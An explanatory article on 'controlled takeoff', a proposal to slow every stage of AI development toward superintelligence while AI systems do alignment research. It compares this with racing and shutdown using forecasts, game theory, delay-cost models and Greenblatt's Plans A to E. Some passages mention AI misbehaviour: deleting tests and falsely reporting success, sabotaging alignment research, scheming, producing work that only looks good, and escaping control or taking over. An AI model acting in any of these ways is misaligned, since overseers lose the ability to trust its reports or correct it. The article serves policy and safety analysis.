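# Controlled AI takeoff: slowing the whole transition to superintelligence and using AI to help align it

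## What a controlled takeoff is

A controlled takeoff is a proposed strategy for building artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human ability. Enforceable limits keep AI development slow at every stage, and AI systems do much of the research meant to make their successors safe. The main alternatives are to race ahead and to stop. The appeal of each option depends heavily on how fast AI would advance if nobody intervened, and forecasters' estimates differ by years.

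### Vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, defines "much better" more exactly as a gap over the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Top-expert AI, one step below superintelligence, matches or beats the best human experts across fields.

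Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from substantially speeding up AI research to being superintelligent. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, this period lasts less than a year. AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, and by December they are superintelligent.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a system to make a program pass its tests, an aligned system fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report success. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work on this problem while humans set the goals and check the results. Misalignment matters more as AI takes over the building of AI. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that full self-improvement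 might increase the risk of humans losing control.

Compute is the hardware that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the calculations it performs. A developer might use one data centre for months to train a model and then for years to answer users' questions with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. The paper gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training compute needed to match it by a factor of about 700.

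Lead time is the time a developer or coalition can spend on safety before a less careful rival overtakes it. If the leading company is four months ahead, it can spend roughly four months on extra testing, as long as nobody steals its work.

### The feedback loop

AI research is cognitive work, so AI can do some of it. Better systems find better training methods, and those methods produce systems that are better at finding the next ones. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, as co-author Eli Lifland described it in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026).

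The loop runs mostly through software. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that a company can apply a better algorithm to its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

Automating coding alone would not be enough for a very fast takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI might speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to interpret the results and decide what to try next. Much larger gains would come once AI also had good "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments.

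This feedback loop is weakened because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. A takeoff accelerates on its own only if AI's research ability improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Otherwise the loop still speeds up progress, but the effect fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

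### How long a takeoff would last by default

The usual baseline is the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow afterwards. For each later milestone, they estimated how long humans alone would take to reach it, then shortened that time to account for the help they expected from AI.

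| Milestone | Ability | Median date | Time to next milestone, humans alone | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and in many cheap copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the best human AI researcher's whole job | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
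| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

So more than a century of human research shrinks to about one year. These estimates are very uncertain. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and the estimate of human research time for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note saying they had relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

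That month Kokotajlo and Lifland, with Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, replaced the forecast with a new model. Its median takeoff is slower, but it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which they based on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. At the median settings, if better taste were the only thing driving progress, each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 20% longer than the one before. Growth in compute and further automation of coding offset some of this slowdown. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

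The 2026 updates moved the start of takeoff more than its length. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo also predicted a slightly faster takeoff than before. But in August the AI Futures Project revised the model again to include the time a company needs to retrain its systems before a new method takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also stated that they were predicting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their forecast therefore assumes no deliberate slowing, which makes it a suitable baseline for a proposal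 to slow down.

There are reasons to doubt these numbers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the December model for its complexity. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, counts 33 parameters in it, and changing one could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That criticism concerns dates, but Kokotajlo himself wrote that he trusted the model even less on takeoff speed. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay an explosion in capabilities even after AI has automated the research.

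Cunningham and colleagues took a different route in September 2026. Rather than forecast dates, they asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

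The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds an estimated 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by at least 1%, enough to produce another 1% of efficiency. This means each full point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

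The economists estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point. The economists consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true average is probably lower than 9%.

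The result is fragile, however. An average over the whole period is a poor guide to the most recent models, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for all methods combined. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips.

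If the economists are right, progress in late 2026 is fast largely because companies keep adding chips, researchers and data. A government can see and restrict much of that. Slowing progress would be harder once the loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself on hardware already installed, which is one reason supporters of a controlled takeoff want limits in place early.

### Two meanings of "slow takeoff"

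In its older use, "slow takeoff" is a forecast about how the technology will develop. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that takeoff would probably be fast, and Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it would be slow. In its newer use, the term refers to a policy that people should make the takeoff slow, whatever speed it would have by default.

Someone who accepts the forecast of a slow takeoff may still reject the policy because they think gradual progress will leave enough time for safety work anyway. Others may want a treaty because they expect a takeoff of a few months. People also mix the two meanings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would leave less unused hardware for a sudden jump. That turns a forecast about slow takeoff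 into a case for building AI soon. But a single company has little control over the speed of takeoff, which depends largely on the technology and the company's rivals. A controlled takeoff, as meant here, requires limits that bind those rivals too.

### Racing, stopping and slowing

The first option is to race and use any lead for safety. A company or country tries to stay ahead of less careful rivals, then slows down near the dangerous stage for as long as its lead lasts. The main appeal is that it needs nobody else's consent. *AI 2027* describes a version of this in one of its two endings. The leading American company sees signs that its systems are sabotaging alignment research, so it slows down and switches to a safer method of development. China, which has stolen the company's model, is only a few months behind. The new systems turn out to be aligned, but this takes some luck, because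 the company has too little time to be sure of it. Lifland, a co-author, told the AXRP podcast that the team had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

A shutdown is a halt to frontier AI development, by international agreement, until it is judged safe to resume. Governments would gather advanced chips in places that other parties to the agreement can inspect, and would forbid using them to build more capable systems. They might still allow existing models to run. Some versions would also restrict research into new algorithms, since better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work. A ban on all large training runs is easy to state and comparatively easy to check, but inspectors would still have to look for covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the other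 parties.

A 2025 post on LessWrong, a web forum where people debate AI risk, used the name "Global Controlled Takeoff" for a plan it compared with a rival, "Global Shutdown". It observed that both plans begin with the same very difficult step, gathering and monitoring chips. In a controlled takeoff, frontier research then continues slowly, and developers use AI systems under close human control to do a great deal of alignment research. The parties might agree on a capability ceiling, a maximum level of AI capability that they raise in steps. Before each increase, they might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aim is to have good evidence before the handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its risks. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, follows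 this approach, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Supporters favour slowing every stage partly because a halt that ended early could leave the remaining stages as fast as before. The LessWrong post favours a shutdown. It considers a controlled takeoff much better than the status quo but doubts that it would be easier to achieve than a shutdown, because the regulator would have to keep distinguishing safer training runs from more dangerous ones under pressure from the companies it regulates.

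## The argument for slowing every stage instead of stopping once

One commenter disagreed with the LessWrong post on shutdown and controlled takeoff, which favored a shutdown. The commenter mainly argued that a controlled takeoff, if it succeeds, "slows down all of takeoff", whereas a shutdown may only postpone it.

### Why a shutdown might only postpone the danger

The commenter had three worries. A shutdown might come before AI systems can do much alignment research, leaving researchers with only weak AI assistants while it lasts. It might accidentally ban a good deal of safety research, because much of that research involves experimenting on advanced models. It might also not last, because new leaders could take over, the balance of power between countries could shift, and small experiments, which are hard to ban, could make AI software more efficient. If the shutdown lapsed after some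 years, developers could go through the rest of takeoff as quickly as they would have without it, at similar risk.

The last worry matters most, since a shutdown that lasted long enough would make up for the other two. The commenter doubted that a shutdown would last until people with deliberately enhanced intelligence had grown up, or until researchers had solved alignment without any very capable model to help them or to test ideas on. The commenter thought a successful controlled takeoff was more likely than either. The commenter objected to a shutdown only as the whole plan, and did not object to a short one as preparation for a controlled takeoff.

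An agreement to go slowly can also lapse. If it does, the safety work done during the slow stages remains. But the parties will have much stronger AI than they would after a failed shutdown, and they will be closer to superintelligence. Which failure is worse depends on how much the parties achieved during the slow years.

### How much research ten extra years would buy

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what AI help could change. One unit is a year's output from all human alignment researchers. Suppose that early AI help, like that from today's models, triples that output, that AI at the level of top experts multiplies it by 30, and that an agreement adds ten years before superintelligence.

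| How the ten years pass | Calculation | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Humans work without AI | 10 × 1 | 10 units |
| Development stops, but today's models stay in use | 10 × 3 | 30 units |
| Five years with early AI help, then five with top-expert AI | 5 × 3 + 5 × 30 | 165 units |

A shutdown that kept today's models running would have to last 55 years to match the controlled takeoff. This ranking doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, since any multiplier above three for top-expert AI puts the controlled takeoff ahead. But experiments will have to show whether such multipliers are justified for AI research.

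So the case for stopping could rest on the danger of running stronger systems, but not on the volume of research. The extra 135 units come from running top-expert AI for five years, and in that time it might escape human control or somebody might steal it.

It could also depend on misleading AI work. If only a tenth of what top-expert AI produced were sound, and reviewers could tell which tenth, the total would drop to 30 units, the same as the shutdown. Misleading work can also do harm, because a false result that gets past the reviewers may persuade people that the next system is safe to build.

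The remaining disagreement is over how long each agreement would last. If both collapsed after five years, each would have produced 15 units, and the controlled takeoff would lose its advantage in volume. Supporters of a shutdown tend to think a simple rule would last longer than a complicated one.

The example also treats thirty years of work done in parallel as equal to thirty years done in sequence. Some research has to wait for earlier results, so a large number of AI researchers working at once would achieve less than the multiplier suggests.

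### Restraint at each new level

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made a much fuller case in 2026 in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls holding back AI development "capability restraint". The basic reason for it is that safety work takes time. At each stage, developers need to make sure that the systems they build next won't destroy humanity, and they fail if the next stage arrives before they have done so.

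Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research helps a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But even if AI systems do most or all of the work, the time they have still matters. In the example above, top-expert AI working for one month produces 2.5 units, which is less than researchers with today's models produce in a year. If a takeoff passes through each stage in weeks, even a thirtyfold speed-up produces little research at each stage.

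He therefore prefers restraints that apply again at each new level of capability, together with a realistic way to meet the standard for the next step. He rejects the idea of a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress and after which the race resumes unchanged. The standards could change with circumstances. If projects outside the agreement were catching up, for example, the parties might have to accept less certainty before moving on.

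This requires a way to approve further development, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting", as well as a way to stop it, or "red-lighting". Plans with only red lights leave open how to use the time gained. Some supporters of a shutdown would use it to make humans more intelligent, but Carlsmith expects most versions of that to take more than a decade, and he doubts the world could keep up a halt for decades. He concedes that red lights alone might be worth having, at least at first, if further progress were dangerous enough and anything subtler proved too complicated.

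Approving each step creates a security problem that a plain halt avoids. Suppose an American company must submit its safety case to an international body before taking the next step. The reviewers need to know how the system works. If some of them are Chinese, or might secretly be working for China, the United States will assume that the company's methods have leaked, and leaked methods would speed up any covert project. A national regulator has an easier job. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and manufacturers can show it their designs without handing them to competitors. No equally neutral body exists between rival powers. The rivals could share all their methods, but the leading country would then lose its advantage in algorithms, and Carlsmith expects its security services to resist that.

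His greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A body that could stop AI development everywhere would need the power to overrule great powers, and governments might end up putting all frontier work into one project. Slowing every stage increases this risk in one way, because somebody has to control very capable systems while the restrictions are in force. But an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with overwhelming power, and slowing down would give people more time to prepare for that.

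Carlsmith is more hopeful about the incentives to cooperate than people who compare AI to an arms race. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and the risk is 60% if its rival builds it first. If the rival is rushing, the country does better to rush too. But if the risk were only 10% when both held back, a country that rushed alone would raise its own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. It would gain only if it valued a world order on its own terms more than 1.8 times as much as a shared one (a 90% chance of survival divided by a 50% chance).

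Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate. Trust matters because a government that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat first. Cooperation could also fail if a government doesn't believe in the risk, since it would see no point in an agreement and would rush whatever the other side did.

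### The overhang objection

An overhang is a stock of unused improvements that builds up while something holds AI development back. During a halt, chips get cheaper and methods get better. When the halt ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, and AI may jump ahead faster than it would have without one.

An essay written for a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum put numbers on this. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued through a halt, developers would get 16 times as much for their money after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Its author thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from fast takeoffs, because they leave little time to study one system before the next arrives. On that view, a halt could increase the danger it was supposed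 to reduce. The author also expected alignment research to stagnate if researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

Better methods would add to the jump. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after a two-year halt, developers would need only an eighth of the compute for the same performance. He expects progress to slow during a halt, though, because fewer people would work on methods and they would have less compute for experiments.

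The effect of a halt also depends on which inputs it covers. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows how a pause that mostly slows software can make the eventual takeoff faster. If companies keep buying chips while their methods don't improve, they can run more AI researchers at once when takeoff begins.

An agreement could also restrict the production of advanced chips and bring existing ones under inspection, so that much less hardware would have built up by the time it ended. The 2023 essay argued against proposals that left hardware research alone, including an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. A shutdown could include the same limits on chips, so the objection is strong against a halt that covers only training, but much weaker as a reason to prefer slowing to stopping.

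Slowing every stage lets governments lift restrictions gradually. Suppose chips become 16 times more cost-effective over ten years under either plan. After a shutdown, developers could use the whole sixteenfold gain at once. If a rising capability ceiling has already let them use a fourfold gain, only another fourfold gain remains. The smaller jump would start from a higher level of capability, however, so it might still be more dangerous. The benefit also depends on governments actually raising the ceiling in small steps. The 2023 essay predicted that they would end a pause abruptly or haphazardly, and a controlled takeoff would face the same political pressures each time governments reviewed the ceiling.

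### Moving fast early and slowing down late

If only the volume of research mattered, the research example would count against slowing every stage. Ten years with top-expert AI would produce 300 units, compared with 165 if five of those years were spent on the early stage instead. The better AI gets at alignment research, the stronger the reason to reach capable systems quickly and save the extra time for later.

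The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives roughly this advice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He divides the future into two phases. The first lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy, and the second is any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He deliberately defines AGI loosely and doesn't sharply distinguish it from superintelligence.

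In the first phase, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the important one will look like. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid safety progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. After that, he expects the easier problems to run out and progress to return to its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

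If progress follows that pattern, an extra month just after AGI adds more safety than a month at any other time. In Bostrom's model, it is often best to pause at that point for months or a few years. When the decision-maker can also choose the length of the first phase, shortening that phase is often best. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an earlier essay, took a similar position for different reasons, arguing that each generation of AI could help align the next and that today's leading companies might find it easier to coordinate than their successors would.

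Bostrom's view conflicts with a controlled takeoff less than it seems to, because takeoff may begin only a little before his second phase. Much of a controlled takeoff would then fall in the period when he also wants to slow down. The remaining disagreements are over how to approach that phase and how long to stay in it.

There are good reasons not to hurry the approach to top-expert AI. Such AI is useful for alignment research only if people can trust its work, so someone has to align the first automated researchers before the thirtyfold gain is of any use. A long pause also takes time to arrange. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, so one company could not pause for years without letting rivals overtake it. Pausing that long at the end would need an agreement between governments, and they would have to negotiate it and set up inspections while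 AI was still weak enough to leave them time.

Bostrom's two phases also fit the feedback loop badly. A company could withhold AGI from the public while using it internally to build something stronger. It would then appear to be pausing in the middle of takeoff. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks the basic trade-offs still apply to a more gradual process.

He is right that slowing down too soon has drawbacks. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and then refuse a later one when they need it more. A slow approach also prolongs the period when AI is good enough to help someone make a biological weapon but not good enough to provide a strong defence. These objections are strongest in the years before takeoff. They are weaker once AI is doing much of the work of improving AI, because very little time may be left by then.

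Part of Bostrom's analysis supports going in steps. In one model, the decision-maker knows only that the system's starting risk is somewhere between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests are crude, since a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times out of ten. Even so, the decision-maker does better by launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures than by fixing a date in advance. A capability ceiling with a safety case before each increase works on the same principle. Bostrom thinks such rules might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that it could be hard to specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

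### What delay costs

Any slowdown postpones the benefits of superintelligence along with its dangers. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent many of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

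(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This tells us little about a slowdown, because hardly anyone who wants to go slowly thinks that the only alternative is never.

The more useful model asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk from AI declines. Bostrom's formula for the best date can be rearranged into a rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

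(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. Carlsmith thinks this is significantly too high, though he says he hasn't fully traced the difference. He uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. He also considers the survival of civilisation as a whole, using a background risk of about 0.1% a year from causes other than AI. The table applies the rule to all three figures, starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe. The calculations for the two death rates use Bostrom's estimate of mortality after a successful launch. The calculation for civilisation is based on the assumption that superintelligence removes the background risk entirely.

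| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Best delay at 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | Best delay at 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | Best delay at 0.1% (Carlsmith's risk to civilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 26 years | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |

Carlsmith's death rate is better for delays of a few years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's 2.5% rate spreads deaths evenly over time, but most of them will come late in people's lives. Over several decades, the people now alive would age and die at a higher rate, so the middle column overstates the longer delays.

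The choice of whose interests to count makes an even larger difference. If risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's figures, which count only people who already exist, is when the chance of killing everyone is about 19%. Under the figures for civilisation, it is better to wait until the chance is about 1%. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he explained that he had planned an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. In the paper, he says he is not advocating any particular policy. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, and worries more about AI killing him before he reaches 65 than about missing its benefits.

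Bostrom's dates also depend on other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with the years they already expect to have, should wait longer. The wait should usually be shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also shortens it, because the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch.

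But counting future generations does not justify waiting for certainty. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers that accumulate during a delay, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Carlsmith likewise criticises advocates of restraint who would demand something close to proof of safety before development resumed. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, perhaps for quite a bit longer, but maybe not for decades.

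The bottom rows of the table are the most encouraging for a controlled takeoff. If AI systems sped up safety research enough to halve the risk each year, someone who cared only about people now alive and someone who cared mainly about future generations would both want to wait four to eight years. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, as it might with little help from AI, their preferred dates could be more than a century apart.

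## Greenblatt's Plans A to E: what more or less lead time allows

A developer that wants to wait four years can do so only if its rivals wait too, or if it is four years ahead of them. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, ranked ways of reducing this risk by how much political will they need. He chose this order because political will largely determines how much lead time anyone gets. Despite the title, he described five plans, which range from a decade of international cooperation to almost no effort.

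### The five plans

| Plan | Political will | Lead time | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety during a slow takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a hurried handoff |
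| D | A small team inside the company cares, with little support | Little or none | Use limited compute to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Little or none | Try to create political will |

Plan A is a controlled takeoff. Plans B and C both involve staying ahead and using the lead for safety. A government secures the lead in Plan B, while a company relies on its own lead in Plan C. In Plan D, the people worried about misalignment have to work with whatever their employer gives them.

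Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between.

### What it is worth to move from one plan to another

The total risk is an average over the plans. For each plan, multiply the probability that the world ends up in it by the risk of takeover there, then add the five results. Moving probability from one plan to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between the two risks. If campaigners could move five percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the total risk would fall by

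0.05 × (75 − 7) = 3.4 percentage points

A world in which almost nobody makes an effort is unlikely to turn straight into one with a ten-year agreement, so smaller moves are more realistic. The 68-point gap between Plans E and A covers four steps, an average of 17 points each. Moving five points of probability up by one average step would lower the total risk by 0.85 points.

Two shifts between plans can reduce risk by similar amounts but require very different work. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 50% in Plan D and 30% in Plan C. Shifting five percentage points of probability from D to C would lower total risk by 1 point, and shifting five from C to A would lower it by 1.15. To get from D to C, a company's leaders have to agree to use its lead time for safety. To get from C to A, the United States and China have to reach an agreement and enforce it for about ten years.

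People can also make a plan safer without making it more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and Plan D a 40% chance. If research removed a tenth of the risk within each plan, the total risk would fall by only 0.07 percentage points through Plan A, which has little risk left to remove, and by 2 points through Plan D.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role. With numbers like those above, this makes sense even for someone who would much prefer Plan A. But where a person should focus depends partly on their job. A researcher at an AI company can do a lot about Plans C and D but very little about a treaty, while the opposite is true for a diplomat.

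These figures are one researcher's judgements, and other informed people would give very different ones. Lead time also doesn't explain the whole gap between 7% and 75%. Governments that manage to cooperate for ten years are probably more competent and more worried about AI than governments that don't, and both would help in other ways, so giving a careless developer ten extra years would not bring its risk down to 7%. The figures also cover only takeover by AI. The 7% leaves out the risk that the body enforcing an agreement turns into a dictatorship, which is the danger that most worries Carlsmith.

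### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later worked out Plan C in much more detail. Their alignment roadmap, which they present as rough research notes, supplements *AI 2040*, a scenario Larsen co-wrote. They assume that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months, and that its leaders would make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. But they also assume these leaders are inclined to keep going and would accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning. The same plan would suit a US government that was unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects but regulated its own companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

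The company passes through four phases.

| Phase | When it starts | The situation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | AI is too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI speeds up the work of AI researchers about threefold | AI is very useful for safety research, but it might be scheming and could do serious harm |
| Pause | AI is capable enough for a handoff, if it were also aligned | The company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on making the handoff safe |
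| After handoff | Humans let AI systems manage what follows | AI systems build and align their successors while dealing with rivals |

Scheming means that an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. Elicitation means getting a system to do work as good as it is capable of. A system capable of excellent safety research may still produce work that only looks good.

The second phase may not be far off. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which would already be past the threefold mark. But their estimate is probably too high, and a self-reported productivity gain may not translate into an equal gain in research.

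Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to pause at the lowest level of capability from which a handoff could work. At a minimum, AI systems at that level can automate AI research and continuing technical work on safety, perhaps after some further training in particular skills. The threshold concerns only capability, so a badly misaligned system could reach it. The company would then have to fix the misalignment during the pause or give up on the handoff.

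Nobody knows how fast AI research would be going by then. Handoff requires AI with some skill at research whose results are hard to check, such as working out whether a safety method will still hold for a more capable system. If AI is comparatively bad at this kind of research, it may be extremely good at ordinary AI research by the time it is ready for handoff. The company would then reach its stopping point further into the takeoff, with more dangerous systems running and less room for mistakes. It could try to train these skills separately so that it could stop sooner.

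### Why a short lead forces a late pause

A company might have a six-month lead over its closest rival, which is careless and will not slow down. If the company stops raising capability for five months and then resumes its old speed, it will be one month ahead. It can use those five months only once, so it has to choose the stage at which they will help most.

The invented multipliers from the earlier research example, 3 for early AI help and 30 for top-expert AI, illustrate the stakes. One unit is again a year's output from all human alignment researchers.

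| How the company spends five months | Calculation | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| All with early AI help | 5/12 × 3 | 1.25 units |
| Two months with early AI help, three with top-expert AI | 2/12 × 3 + 3/12 × 30 | 8 units |
| All with top-expert AI | 5/12 × 30 | 12.5 units |

Each month moved to the earlier stage reduces the total work done by 2.25 units. If making the handoff safe took 10 units, the company could slow down early for about one month, but would run out of time if it slowed down for two. With a ten-year lead, top-expert AI could do the same 10 units in four months, leaving more than nine and a half years to go carefully through the earlier stages or check the results.

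This reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to approach quickly and slow down at the end, and it matters most when time is scarce. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore think a company in this position should accept some extra risk of losing control of its systems as they become more capable, to leave more time to make the handoff safe.

The argument depends on the danger being fairly low before the pause. If AI becomes dangerous well before it is capable enough for a handoff, a company that hurries to the threshold may never get to use the time it saved. Greenblatt and Larsen recognise another natural stopping point, when the company might not be able to control more capable AI. But they think pausing there would probably raise the overall risk in Plan C, because it would leave less time to prepare the handoff. The company could pause at both points if it had a large enough lead, though they consider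 such a lead unlikely.

They describe a more surprising exception, which arises when a company's security is poor. Suppose most of China's progress comes from stolen American models and methods. The American company then gains little by going faster, because whatever it builds soon helps China too. It would give up almost nothing by slowing to the speed China could manage unaided. It could spread the extra time over the whole takeoff and might never need a clear pause.

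A company might also go beyond the threshold without handing over, since more capable systems could do better safety research if people could control them and get honest work out of them. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that this would help much, because human reviewers would have to understand the research before anyone relied on it, so the speed of human review would mostly limit progress. Going further makes more sense if the company already has an alignment method that it trusts at a higher capability level but hasn't finished preparing the handoff, or if its safety team can't stop the next training run.

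Under Plan A, developers also pause at about the level of top-expert AI. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, that pause would come in the mid-2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes vast numbers of AI researchers working on alignment during the pause, before a handover in about 2040. So extra lead time affects how developers reach the stopping point and how long they can stay there much more than it affects where they stop. A company with six months has to rush through the earlier stages, while the countries in Plan A raise a shared capability ceiling in steps. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

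### What AI systems must be like for a safe handoff

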